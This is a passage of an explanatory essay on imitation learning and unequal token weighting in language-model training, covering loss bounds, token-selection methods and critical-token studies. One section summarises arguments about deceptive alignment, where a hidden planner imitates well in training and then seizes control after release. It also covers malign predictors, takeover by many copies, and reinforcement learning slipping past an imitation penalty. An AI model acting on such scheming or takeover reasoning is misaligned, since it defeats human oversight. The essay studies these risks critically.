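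A more serious problem arises when the imitator can't copy the demonstrator exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which minimising log loss selects an imitator whose squared distance from the demonstrator exceeds the best available imitator's by a factor proportional to the sequence length. For sequences of 1,000 steps, that factor could be roughly a thousand. In the worst cases, the selected imitator is useless even though a good one is available.

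Changing the weights wouldn't solve this problem in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a factor proportional to length is unavoidable, in the worst case, for any method that minimises a sum of per-step losses. A method that compares whole sequences avoids this factor but requires an impractical optimisation. For one simple family of models, they show that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor from growing substantially with length, assuming that a standard cryptographic problem is hard. But these results concern the distance between distributions. An imitator could be far from the demonstrator because of harmless differences, and a weighted loss might still improve its performance.

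### Rounded actions

Robots add another source of error. A steering angle can take any value, but models built like language models choose from a finite list of tokens, so developers often round each action to the nearest available value. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, extend the theory to this case. For a stochastic demonstrator and rewards of at most 1 per step, they show that, up to a constant factor,

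shortfall ≤ H × √(log(|Π|/δ) / n) + H² × ε

where H is the number of steps and ε is the average rounding error. More demonstrations shrink only the first term. Training measures log loss on the rounded actions, so an imitator could predict every token perfectly and still drift away from the demonstrator.

The result depends mainly on the system being stable, so that the effects of a small deviation die out, and on the imitator behaving similarly in similar situations. Cao and Xie also assume that small changes in situation or action change the reward only slightly. Together, these assumptions nearly exclude critical steps. For example, a slightly misaligned gripper can fail to pick up a hammer, and the effect of that failure doesn't die out.

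The choice of rounding method matters too. Dividing the range of each action into small bins guarantees that rounding changes each action only slightly. A learned method may have a tiny average error on the demonstrations but round two nearly identical actions to quite different values. Cao and Xie construct a case where the average rounding error is arbitrarily small, but the imitator loses a fixed amount of reward per step even with unlimited data.

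They also propose a way to reduce the H² in the rounding term to H. The imitator learns a simulator, plays out the whole task in it from the real starting point, and then carries out the resulting actions without observing what happens. A car that drove this way for ten minutes couldn't brake for a pedestrian it hadn't simulated. Cao and Xie suggest that using the method over short stretches might make the simulator easier to learn. Shorter stretches would also limit how long the car drives without observing the road.

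### One drive in ten thousand

Even if all of Foster and colleagues' conditions hold, the guarantee leaves room for failures in rare situations. Suppose log(|Π|/δ) is 1,000 and there are a million recorded drives. The bound on h² is then 2 × 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.002. Suppose also that in one drive out of 10,000, a child runs out from between parked cars. If the demonstrator always brakes and the imitator never does, but the two are otherwise identical, the imitator still satisfies the bound.

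The drives in which the demonstrator brakes for a child have a total probability of 0.0001, and the imitator never produces them. It instead produces drives in which it fails to brake, which also have a total probability of 0.0001 and which the demonstrator never produces. Each group adds 0.0001 to h², for a total of 0.0002. This makes the imitator ten times closer to the demonstrator than the bound requires, even though it fails to brake for a child every time.

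More generally, if an imitator always fails in a situation that occurs in a fraction f of sequences, h² is 2f. The bound excludes such an imitator only when n × f, the expected number of recorded examples of the situation, exceeds log(|Π|/δ), which is 1,000 here. A million drives include only about 100 examples of a child running into the road, which is too few.

A failure that the bound permits may still be unlikely. If the imitator gave braking a probability of zero, its loss on those 100 drives would be infinite. With a probability of 0.01, the drives would add about 460 nats to the total loss. Since Π includes an exact copy of the demonstrator, which has zero loss on these drives, exact minimisation would produce an imitator that brakes in all 100. It could then fail only when a child appears in a way that the recordings don't cover.

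Real training stops before the minimum, though. Spread over a million drives of 6,000 steps each, 460 nats is less than a ten-millionth of a nat per step. A developer watching the average loss would be unlikely to notice it. The bound from Foster and colleagues allows for incomplete training, but it loosens only gradually as the error grows, so an error this small barely changes it.

For a deterministic demonstrator, the guarantee depends on the stakes only through R. If a good drive scores 1 and a bad one 0, the bound on the shortfall is 0.008 and the actual shortfall is 0.0001. If hitting a child scores −999, R is 1,000, the actual shortfall rises to 0.1, and the bound rises to 8, which is eight times the value of a good drive. R is the same whether every drive contains a chance to hit a child or only one in a billion does. In contrast, the performance difference formula weights each mismatch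 by its effect on the outcome.

The bound for stochastic demonstrators reflects the stakes of decisions more, since σ² depends on Q. But σ² only accounts for actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes. If a driver always brakes for children, those decisions add nothing to σ², however bad it would be not to brake.

### An imitator that asks for help

A guarantee in terms of R is worthless if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, set no such limit. They argue that if a demonstrator never does something, "there might be an arbitrarily good reason for that." They therefore design their imitator to keep events unlikely if the demonstrator makes them unlikely, without identifying which of those events are bad. The imitator also has to learn while acting and cannot restart after a mistake.

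The imitator keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates each model's probability as it observes the demonstrator's actions. At every step, a model counts as leading if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of all the models ranked at or above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to that action. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator defers to the demonstrator.

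For example, one leading model of a driver might assign probability 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to carrying on, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.6, carries on with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.3. If any leading model assigned zero probability to carrying on, the imitator would never carry on by its own choice.

As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the leading ones, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. Requests for help raise the action's overall probability a little, because the demonstrator may choose it when asked. If the first model in the example is the true one, the imitator carries on by itself with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.3. The driver then carries on in 10% of the cases where the imitator asks, so the overall probability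 of carrying on is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.13. These excesses compound over many steps. Cohen and colleagues bound them by proving that requests become rarer over time, and conclude that an event's probability under the imitator approaches zero as its probability under the demonstrator does.

A simulation illustrates this with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considers about half a million models of the agent's choices. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

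The proven bound is far weaker than that performance. With two possible actions, 1,000 steps, an initial probability of 0.01 for the true model, and an α of 0.0001, the formula gives a bound below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is smaller than one in 10 to the power of seven million. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the true model ever drops out of the leading group, which has a probability of up to α divided by the true model's initial probability, here 1%. Reducing α lowers this probability but makes the rest of the bound worse. The result shows that this kind of safety is possible in principle, but it wouldn't certify a real system.

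The method offers a sensible way to handle rare critical steps. When there are few examples of a situation, the leading models are likely to disagree about it, so the imitator asks for help. It can do this without knowing the stakes, but that also means it asks as readily about a restaurant's decor as about a child in the road. If all the leading models agree on the wrong action, the imitator will not ask. The proof rules out lasting errors of this kind by assuming that the true model is on the list, an assumption that Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic.

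### The case that imitators won't cause extinction

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a much broader argument. They expect that advanced AI systems trained to imitate people would neither take total control over humanity nor let everyone die. No human has ever gained such control, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had it. An AI that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should be a good one.

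The paper answers six objections, most of which involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own goals. Two of these depend on mistakes at a few well-chosen moments, which would barely raise the average loss.

The first is deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter take the idea from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues and adapt it to imitators. A goal-directed process inside the network might imitate people perfectly during training, so that training does not change it, and then seize control after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process has no reason to believe in a world that continues after its next prediction. They add that its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part of the network that does the imitating. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should gradually replace the process with something simpler. They admit that this argument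 is not conclusive and that it depends partly on the network's design.

The other comes from Paul Christiano, who suggested in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data. These beings could match human behaviour for a long time and then insert a mistake when it serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to pick our world from a range of possible worlds. A predictor could use that same range directly, without the beings, and would prefer this explanation because it is simpler.

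Cohen and Hutter could fairly say that their case depends very little on accuracy at rare critical steps. A car that never brakes for children imitates a driver very badly, but that error is not an attempt to take control of humanity. Taking control would require a long series of competent actions that no person would take. If an imitator departs from human behaviour on 1% of steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of 100 departures in a row is 1 in 10^200.

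A critic would attack the assumption of independence. Each action changes the situation for the next one, so a single strange step can lead to situations that no demonstrator ever recorded, where further errors are more likely. The critic could add that nobody has been able to take control of humanity, so the record doesn't show what people would do if they could. Cohen and Hutter could reply that a faithful imitator wouldn't be able to take control either. That is a reasonable answer for one imitator working at human speed, but it relies on the imitator's limited power for safety, and thousands of fast copies working together might be able to do things that no demonstrator could.

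An imitator can also contribute to a disaster without taking control of anything. Suppose that experts always refuse to help build a biological weapon, but their imitator agrees once in every 1,000 requests. Someone who keeps asking will probably get help. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't address this kind of failure at a rare critical step. Their argument against takeover can hold despite many such failures, as long as the failures don't combine into a coherent plan. A low average loss can't rule out such a plan, so the argument depends mostly on the reasons for doubting that a hidden planner would develop.

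Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitators, and consider AI systems that plan over the long term a real extinction risk. Many developers combine the two approaches by training a model to imitate, then improving it with reinforcement learning and a penalty for straying too far from the imitator's probabilities. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that an advanced system could get around this penalty even if the imitator is a very good predictor. An imitator that is uncertain what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation has to spread its probability over many actions, so the penalty for choosing one of them is small. A system that searches for reward has an incentive to find such situations, so errors that were harmless in the imitator can become dangerous.

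Cohen and his co-authors found that the systems of the time were too weak to show this failure exactly, but their experiment on a language model gave some evidence that the theory is relevant in practice. They propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", a stricter rule that excludes an action if there is serious doubt about whether the person would ever take it.

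## Language models trained on selected tokens

A bound on the average loss does not determine which tokens a model improves on as the average falls. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured this in *RHO-1* for TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. They continued its training on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, saved a copy after every billion tokens, and computed each copy's loss on each of about 320,000 held-out tokens. They then fitted a straight line to each token's losses to see whether they rose or fell.

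The fall in average loss came from only 26% of the tokens, those whose fitted loss fell by more than 0.2 nats. (A fall of 0.2 nats raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.61.) The fitted loss rose by more than 0.2 nats for 12% of the tokens, stayed low for 51%, and stayed high for 11%.

Lin and colleagues regard tokens with a steadily low loss as already learned, and suspect that those with a steadily high loss are inherently unpredictable. Many other tokens had losses that kept fluctuating, mostly in messy text such as gibberish, timetables and bibliographies. This is a plausible account of most tokens, but the "learned" ones could still include important mistakes. For example, an imitator that stops at 90% of red lights has a loss of only 0.105 on those decisions, which would put them in the low-loss group.

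In *MiLe Loss*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2023) grouped tokens by frequency instead. They tested LLaMA, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, on the Pile, a large collection of English text. The model's perplexity (e raised to the average log loss) was about 4 on the common tokens that make up 80% of the text, 14 on the next 15%, and 16 on the rarest 5%. The average losses are therefore roughly 1.5, 2.6 and 2.75 nats, so the rarest tokens contribute about 8% of the total loss and the common ones nearly 70%.

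Su and colleagues conclude that common tokens can overwhelm training and cause the model to neglect rare ones. The higher loss they found on rare tokens doesn't establish this, because even a perfect model has a higher loss on rarer outcomes, such as the driver's right turns at the fork. Gu and colleagues did show, in experiments with invented biographies, that models can neglect rare material.

### Training on excess loss

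Lin and colleagues' remedy, which they call selective language modeling, begins with a reference model trained on a small amount of high-quality text. For mathematics, they used half a billion tokens of synthetic and hand-picked material. The reference model computes its loss on every token in the much larger training corpus. The main model then trains on that corpus, and within each batch of text the training program ranks the tokens by

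excess loss = loss under the main model − loss under the reference model

Only the top 60% of tokens count towards the training loss for TinyLlama, and the top 70% for the larger Mistral-7B. Both models still read the other tokens as context.

For example, a closing bracket might have a loss of 0.02 under both the main model and the reference model, so its excess loss is zero. The digits of a forum timestamp might have a loss of 6.0 under the main model and 6.1 under the reference model, an excess of −0.1. A step in a derivation might have losses of 2.5 and 0.7, an excess of 1.8. The method would favour the derivation step over the bracket, which the main model already predicts well, and the timestamp, which neither model can predict. If the main model's loss on the derivation step later falls to the reference model's level, the excess loss disappears and training shifts to other tokens.

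The main experiments compared this with ordinary training, using the same starting model and corpus. The table gives average percent accuracy on sets of mathematics tests and some further comparisons from the paper.

| Model and reference | All tokens | Selected tokens | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, curated reference data, nine tests | 21.6 | 38.1 | 16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, curated reference data, nine tests | 55.8 | 66.2 | 10.4 |
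| The same TinyLlama models after fine-tuning, seven tests | 50.7 | 56.9 | 6.2 |
| The same Mistral-7B models after fine-tuning, seven tests | 72.6 | 75.3 | 2.7 |
| TinyLlama, reference trained on the corpus itself, six tests | 21.5 | 24.8 | 3.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, TinyLlama as the reference, nine tests | 43.5 | 44.4 | 0.9 |

Training on selected tokens raised TinyLlama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 6.4% to 29.8%. Selection also helped outside mathematics. When Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics, its average score on 15 tests was 6.8 points higher with selection than without.

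The savings in computation are less clear. TinyLlama learned from only 9 billion of the 15 billion tokens, but both it and the reference model had to process all 15 billion to compute the ranking. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Kaddour and colleagues that choosing examples within a batch isn't computationally efficient. They also note that the subtraction comes from RHO-LOSS, a 2022 method for choosing whole training examples.

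### What the gains measure

Much of the gain in mathematics probably comes from the curated data. That half-billion-token collection influenced the selected-token model through the reference model, but it had no influence on the model trained on all tokens. In another set of runs, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the ordinary web corpus, and the best gain was 3.3 points. On the same six tests, the gain with curated data works out at 22.6 points. The runs without curated data used different selection rules, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that most of the benefit depends on training the reference model on good examples of what to learn.

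The fine-tuning results support this interpretation. After both versions of each model were trained on the same 69,000 worked problems, the advantage of selection shrank to 6.2 points for TinyLlama and 2.7 for Mistral-7B. The models trained without selection had apparently learned some of the same things from the worked problems.

Excess loss is high when the main model gives a token a much lower probability than the reference model does. It therefore identifies tokens that a model can learn and that resemble the reference data, but it doesn't account for a token's consequences. Suppose the main model gives the correct minus sign in an equation a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.99, for an excess loss of 0.68 nats. Elsewhere in the solution, the main model gives the word "hence" a probability of 0.05, while the reference model, which trained on text in that style, gives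 it 0.2. The excess loss of "hence" is 1.39 nats, so it ranks above the minus sign, even though only the sign affects whether the answer is correct.

Selection can also drop a critical token because the reference model shares the main model's weakness. If both give the right action a probability of 0.9, the token's excess loss is zero. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe this as a ceiling in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, because if the reference model fails to recognise a complex reasoning step, selection excludes that step from the main model's training.

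Developers can still account for stakes through their choice of reference data. If that data contained many examples of people handling emergencies well, similar passages in the corpus would tend to have a higher excess loss. Lin and colleagues propose something similar for alignment, with a reference model that emphasises helpful, truthful and harmless text. But the information about stakes would then come from the developers' judgement, and the loss would only help find tokens that match it.

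These gains are good evidence that uniform weighting is an inefficient way to teach a model the contents of a curated collection. They don't show whether uniform weighting gives consequential tokens too little weight. Accuracy on mathematics problems measures outcomes, so selection must have improved predictions of some tokens that determine answers, but it may have improved predictions of mathematical text in general. A more informative experiment would identify the decisive tokens independently and compare each method's improvement on them with its improvement on other tokens of similar difficulty.

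Selection could also make a model worse at critical decisions that the reference data don't cover. The loss on unselected tokens rose significantly during the mathematics runs. Lin and colleagues report no adverse effects so far, but acknowledge that some training on general text might prevent overfitting. They also show that accuracy rose as the loss on selected tokens fell, and argue that learning the unselected tokens can hurt performance. The evidence for that second conclusion is weak, because it is a correlation across five checkpoints of a training run designed to ignore those tokens.

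### When several words would be right

Focal loss is a simpler way to concentrate on difficult tokens, and needs no reference model. Researchers in object detection introduced it in 2017 to stop easy background regions from dominating the training of image models. If p is the probability the model gave to the recorded token,

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

where γ is a setting of zero or more. At γ = 0 this is ordinary log loss. At γ = 1, a token with a probability of 0.99 keeps only 1% of its log loss, while one with a probability of 0.18 keeps 82%.

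In object detection, each object has one correct label, so a low probability for that label indicates a mistake, but text can often continue in several valid ways. Su and colleagues give the example "I like playing", which could be followed by words such as "basketball", "football" or "golf". A good model might give "basketball" a probability of 0.18. Focal loss treats this as a hard case and keeps most of the token's weight, even if 0.18 is the correct probability and the model has nothing left to learn.

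Worse, focal loss weights the action, which changes the target. At the fork, the imitator that minimises expected focal loss with γ = 1 turns left on about 62% of days instead of 70%, even with unlimited data.

MiLe Loss, Su and colleagues' alternative, uses the entropy of the model's prediction instead:

MiLe loss = −(1 + H)^γ × log p, with H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. If the model divides its probability equally among six sports, H is 1.79, and with γ = 1 the weight is 2.8. If it divides its probability equally among all the tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000, the weight is 11.4. Focal loss would give nearly full weight in both cases, but MiLe Loss gives a choice between a few sensible words much less weight than complete uncertainty. This weight also depends on the situation rather than the action, so all the possible sports get the same weight. The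 true probabilities therefore remain the target, as long as training treats the factor as a constant in each update.

Entropy is still an imperfect guide to what a model needs to learn. It is high when the model knows that many names could come next, and equally high when only one name is right but the model doesn't know which. Su and colleagues also warn that noisy text tends to have high entropy, so their method could amplify the noise. Confident mistakes are a more serious problem for critical steps. If a driving model with only two options gives "carry on" a probability of 0.99 when it should brake, the entropy is about 0.06, so MiLe Loss gives that step a weight of about 1.06, close to the minimum.

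MiLe Loss brought modest and somewhat uneven improvements over log loss when Su and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. For the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy on eight common-sense tests from 57.6% to 58.0% without examples in the prompt, and from 58.7% to 59.7% with five. Focal loss did slightly worse than log loss in both cases, but it had the highest average at 1.2 billion parameters. After 200 billion tokens, the largest model's advantage from MiLe Loss had grown from 1.0 to 1.3 points with five examples but had shrunk from 0.7 to 0.3 with one.

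The clearest gain was on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, where accuracy without examples in the prompt rose from 17.1% to 20.6%, which is consistent with better learning of rare information. Perplexity fell noticeably on the rarer tokens and rose very slightly on the common ones. Because common tokens dominate the text, overall perplexity rose from 5.473 to 5.492. A developer choosing between the two models by average loss would therefore have rejected the one that did better on most of the tests.

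Lin and colleagues also selected tokens by entropy, but in the opposite direction. In one run, they kept the 70% of tokens on which a reference model trained on the ordinary corpus had the lowest entropy, and TinyLlama's average accuracy rose from 21.5% to 23.0%. Discarding uncertain tokens therefore helped this model, although other models had improved when such tokens were given more weight. The difference may come from the data, since the mathematical web pages contained a lot of clutter that no model could predict, or from the stage of training, since TinyLlama had already trained extensively. Either way, a token's high entropy isn't enough to determine whether it should get more weight or less.

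### Ignoring improbable tokens

The strongest evidence for giving improbable tokens less weight comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model that has already learned from a large body of text trains on example answers. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared log loss with several alternatives at this stage. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, reported the same pattern on fewer models and tests. Their alternatives include a family of losses

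loss = (1 − p^α) / α

where p is again the probability of the recorded token. As α approaches zero, this becomes log loss. At α = 1 it is simply 1 − p, a linear loss. Unlike log loss, the linear loss is never more than 1, so a token that the model considers nearly impossible can't dominate training.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on worked solutions with log loss raised its average accuracy on five tests from 15.0% to 17.0%, but lowered it on three of them. The linear loss raised the average to 32.8%. Log loss restricted to tokens with a probability of at least 0.2 raised it to 32.0%, so nearly all the benefit came from ignoring improbable tokens. After further tests, Li and colleagues attributed most of the damage from log loss to the least probable tenth of the tokens. They also found large gains on three other models.

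Their explanation is that the model already knows a lot of mathematics, and many of the tokens it finds improbable are noise. Worked solutions may contain unusual phrasing, skipped steps or mistakes. Log loss penalizes the model most on these tokens, so it trains a capable model to imitate details that don't help it solve problems.

The result reversed on unfamiliar material. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on puzzles that involve reading a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the puzzles after training with log loss and none after training with the linear loss. Three smaller or less suitable models solved about 1% with log loss and none with the linear loss. In medical reasoning, where the models had partial knowledge, log loss did better on three of four models, but the differences were small.

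Li and colleagues found that the linear loss tended to work better when the average probability a model gave to the training answers before fine-tuning was high, and log loss when it was low. This average was about 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medicine and 0.01 for the puzzles.

The linear loss also changes the target, but in the opposite direction from focal loss. An imitator that minimises it turns left at the fork every time, because left is the more common choice. This could explain part of the gain in mathematics, because a model that sticks to its most likely method is usually correct more often than one that reproduces the variety of human solutions.

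### What happens to a rare critical token

The effect of each loss on a critical token depends on how much probability the model already gives that token. The table shows how strongly one example pushes up the recorded token's score.

| Current probability | Log loss | Linear loss | Log loss, only if p ≥ 0.2 | Focal loss, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0 | 1.03 |
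| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

For example, a model that operates a computer should ask for permission before it deletes files. If it gives asking a probability of 0.01, an example of asking has a push of 0.99 under log loss but only 0.0099 under the linear loss. With a cut-off at 0.2, the example has no direct effect, and the probability of asking can rise only as a side effect of training on other tokens. The model might never learn to ask, even if the examples are perfect and the consequences of not asking are severe.

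The average probability that Li and colleagues use as a guide might not reveal this problem. A model could give an average probability of 0.8 to the tokens in a set of computer tasks and still give 0.01 to the few that make up requests for permission. The linear loss would then seem right for the domain, even though it would be wrong for those tokens. Li and colleagues don't test such a case, since they compare whole domains in which the model is strong or weak on average.

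If the model already gives asking a probability of 0.5, the comparison is less clear because the critical token competes with others. In the earlier example with 999 ordinary steps and one critical step, the ordinary steps' combined push is about 20 times the critical step's under log loss and about 40 times under the linear loss. Under focal loss, it is only half the critical step's. Focal loss helps when a critical step competes with many steps that the model already predicts with high probability.

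Unpredictable words have the opposite effect. The word "basketball", with a probability of 0.18, gets a push of 0.82 under log loss and 0.93 under focal loss, both stronger than a critical token gets at 0.5. Under the linear loss it gets a push of 0.15, less than the critical token's 0.25. A linear loss may therefore help the model concentrate on a half-learned decision in text full of arbitrary word choices.

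Focal loss has another disadvantage for decisions that must be extremely reliable. When the correct token already has a probability of 0.99, the gradient under focal loss is only about a fiftieth of the already small gradient under log loss.

### Focal loss and variety in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often makes a model's answers more uniform. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) suggests that this happens because models forget some of what they learned earlier and neglect uncommon patterns in the fine-tuning data. The paper tests focal loss as a remedy for the neglect.

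For each prompt, they measured how much a model's answers overlapped in words and phrases, on a scale from 0 to 100. Mistral-12B's short stories had an overlap of 22.5 after fine-tuning with log loss and 16.8 after fine-tuning with focal loss. Another language model rated the quality of the stories at 4.8 and 4.7 out of 5, respectively. The other five models also wrote more varied stories with focal loss, though these were sometimes slightly lower in quality.

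Klypa and Cherednichenko take this as evidence that log loss neglects rare samples. But focal loss pulls probabilities towards an even split, so it would produce more variety even if log loss had not neglected them. An imitator that turns left on 62% of days instead of 70% varies its turns more without having learned anything new about right turns. To separate the two explanations, one could check whether focal loss brings the probabilities of uncommon continuations closer to their true frequencies on held-out data.

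They also designed a loss, TOFU, that combines the focal weighting with a method for reducing forgetting. On math problems, TOFU made models more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, but generally not more likely to solve it in any one attempt. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 81.7% with log loss to 88.0%, while the average success rate per attempt fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. In other cases the average usually fell by much less, and for one model it rose slightly on one test.

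More varied attempts are useful when a person or program can check the answers and keep a correct one. Many critical decisions allow only one attempt, so they depend on the success rate per attempt. A driving model that brakes less reliably is worse, even if it sometimes finds an excellent way to avoid a collision. Klypa and Cherednichenko don't measure consequential tokens separately, so their results can't show whether TOFU made the decisive steps less reliable or only changed how the models approached the problems.

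### Token priority and long texts

In a position paper, Shen and colleagues make a general case for weighting tokens unequally in fine-tuning. They argue that a few tokens carry most of the useful information, and that frequent, easy tokens use up the capacity for learning before the model can master the rest, a problem they call gradient starvation. They also suggest that reinforcement learning generalises better than fine-tuning partly because rewards concentrate learning on the decisions that matter.

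The paper overstates the mechanism. It claims that the gradient is on average much larger for an easy token than for a hard one, but log loss pushes harder on the scores of hard tokens. Easy tokens can dominate only because there are so many of them. (The paper's summary table also reverses Rho-1's rule, showing it as keeping tokens on which the main model has a lower loss than the reference model.)

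The paper surveys many methods that followed Rho-1. Some, including ssToken and Token Cleaning (both 2025), use the model's own progress in training to choose tokens. T3S (2026) ignores tokens that the model learns early. T-SHIRT scores passages as well as individual tokens, because neighbouring tokens can have very different scores. Most of these methods infer a token's value from the model's loss, confidence or learning speed. Shen and colleagues warn that relying on such signals can lead researchers to mistake confidence for correctness, and that models can be confident about false statements.

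A few methods select tokens using information more closely related to the consequences of an error. Some use labels of which statements are factual. SFTKey, from 2025, trains only on the final answer, not the reasoning before it. But in a long calculation, the decisive step often comes well before the answer. If a model chooses the wrong equation in its second line, extra training on the final number may do little to correct that. Shen and colleagues note that other methods emphasise the reasoning instead, and regard the conflict as unresolved.

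Helm and colleagues use unequal weights for a different purpose, to make models better at using information from far back in a text. They compare the confidence of a model that reads a long context with that of a model that reads only a short one, and use the difference to weight the tokens. They found that unequal weights improved performance on tasks with long texts. This would help a model use an instruction from fifty pages earlier not to delete a certain folder, but it would help equally with a minor detail such as the colour of a character's hat. The weights depend on how much the distant text helps prediction, regardless of what the information is for.

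Lin and colleagues suggest that very large models may learn to concentrate on useful data without token selection, but they tested selection only on models of up to 7 billion parameters and fewer than 100 billion tokens. Shen and colleagues reject the idea that scale alone will solve the problem, but provide no new experiments. Li and colleagues' results on mathematics give Shen and colleagues some support, because the advantage of the linear loss over log loss grew as models went from 3 to 32 billion parameters. However, the larger models did better when they ignored improbable tokens, which suggests that this training would work poorly for any rare critical decision they hadn't already partly learned.

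## Which tokens decide the outcome of a language model's answer

When a program can check the answer, researchers can directly test whether the answer depends on a particular token, which neither the token's loss nor its excess loss shows. They fix the text before that token, have the model finish it many times, and count how often these continuations, called rollouts, reach the right answer. They then add the token to the fixed text and repeat the process. The change in the success rate is the token's effect on the outcome.

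### Measuring a token's effect

Suppose a shop takes $20 off the price of a coat, and a model solving the problem has written "The price falls". The next word is "by" with probability 0.7 and "to" with probability 0.3. After "by", 80% of rollouts reach the right answer. After "to", only 10% do, because the model usually goes on to treat $20 as the new price. Before the model writes either word, its chance of success is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%, or 59%. Writing "by" raises that chance by 21 percentage points, and writing "to" lowers it by 49.

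A token's Q is the success rate after that token when the model itself chooses every later token. The stakes of the choice are the 70-point difference in Q between the two words.

The effect of a token also depends on the probability p that the model gave it:

effect = (1 − p) × (success rate after the token − average success rate after the alternatives)

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, choosing that token can change the success rate by at most one percentage point, even if every alternative would ruin the answer. Comparing success rates before and after a token therefore finds choices that the model could easily have made differently, but misses high-stakes choices that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

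Forcing the model to take an alternative avoids this problem. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from a model's correct solutions and replaces each token in turn with the next most probable ones. If every reasonable replacement leads the model to a wrong answer, the method marks the original token as critical, however confident the model was in it.

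### Where wrong answers go wrong

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) applied the rollout test to wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B, sampling 64 rollouts after every token. They define the critical token as the first one after which no rollout succeeds, provided that fewer than 5% succeed after every later token. All 100 wrong solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset contained a critical token, as did 99 of 100 wrong solutions to school problems from GSM8K.

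Finding such tokens is unsurprising because a finished wrong solution has a success rate of zero, so the rate has to reach zero somewhere, although it could have declined gradually. In a more informative test, the researchers banned the critical token and made the model choose another. A single attempt then succeeded about 30% of the time, and at least one of 64 attempts succeeded for over 90% of the problems. In one solution, the critical token was "owed", and replacing it with a word such as "paid" made a correct answer much more likely. *Finding the Cracks* (2026), which identified critical tokens in a different way, included a control and found that replacing those tokens improved accuracy much more than replacing random ones.

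The critical token differed from the token that human annotators had marked as the error in 65% of the school problems and 87% of the competition problems. In the competition problems, it came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times. A choice of words that looks harmless can apparently commit a model to a later mistake. In other cases, the model could still recover after a visible mistake. Of the 100 critical tokens in the school problems, 32 were numbers and 15 were punctuation marks.

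Testing every token of one wrong solution with rollouts required about 581,000 extra tokens for a school problem and 7.6 million for a competition problem. Lin, Liang and colleagues therefore also trained one model on correct solutions and another on wrong ones, and looked for tokens to which only the second model gave a high probability. Rho-1's excess loss also compares two models, but their comparison includes information about outcomes. They used it to penalise those tokens in wrong solutions during further training. Average accuracy on GSM8K across three models rose to 77.2%, compared with 75.4% for the best of the other methods they tested.

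### Tokens that help and tokens that hurt

Correct solutions contain decisive tokens too. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, calls a token pivotal if it sharply raises or lowers the chance of success. In its main example, GPT-4o solves a competition problem that it gets right 31% of the time. The report estimates the success rate after each token from 529 rollouts, which keeps the standard error below about 2 percentage points. The word "negative" turned likely failure into likely success. Later, the token "(a)" put the solution at risk again, although this attempt still reached the right answer.

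GPT-4o had given "negative" a probability of 0.31 and "(a)" a probability of 0.12. If a model with those probabilities were trained on this solution with log loss, the push towards "(a)" would be 0.88 and the push towards "negative" would be 0.69. Training would reinforce "(a)", the harmful token, more than "negative", the helpful one, because "(a)" was less probable. Many other tokens in the solution had probabilities far below 0.31 and hardly affected the outcome.

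To find pivotal tokens with less computation, the Phi-4 team repeatedly split a solution into shorter segments, and stopped splitting a segment once the success rate at its end was close to the rate at its start. This method can miss a helpful token and a harmful one in the same segment if their effects cancel out. The team searched only questions that the model answered correctly 20% to 80% of the time, since pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions.

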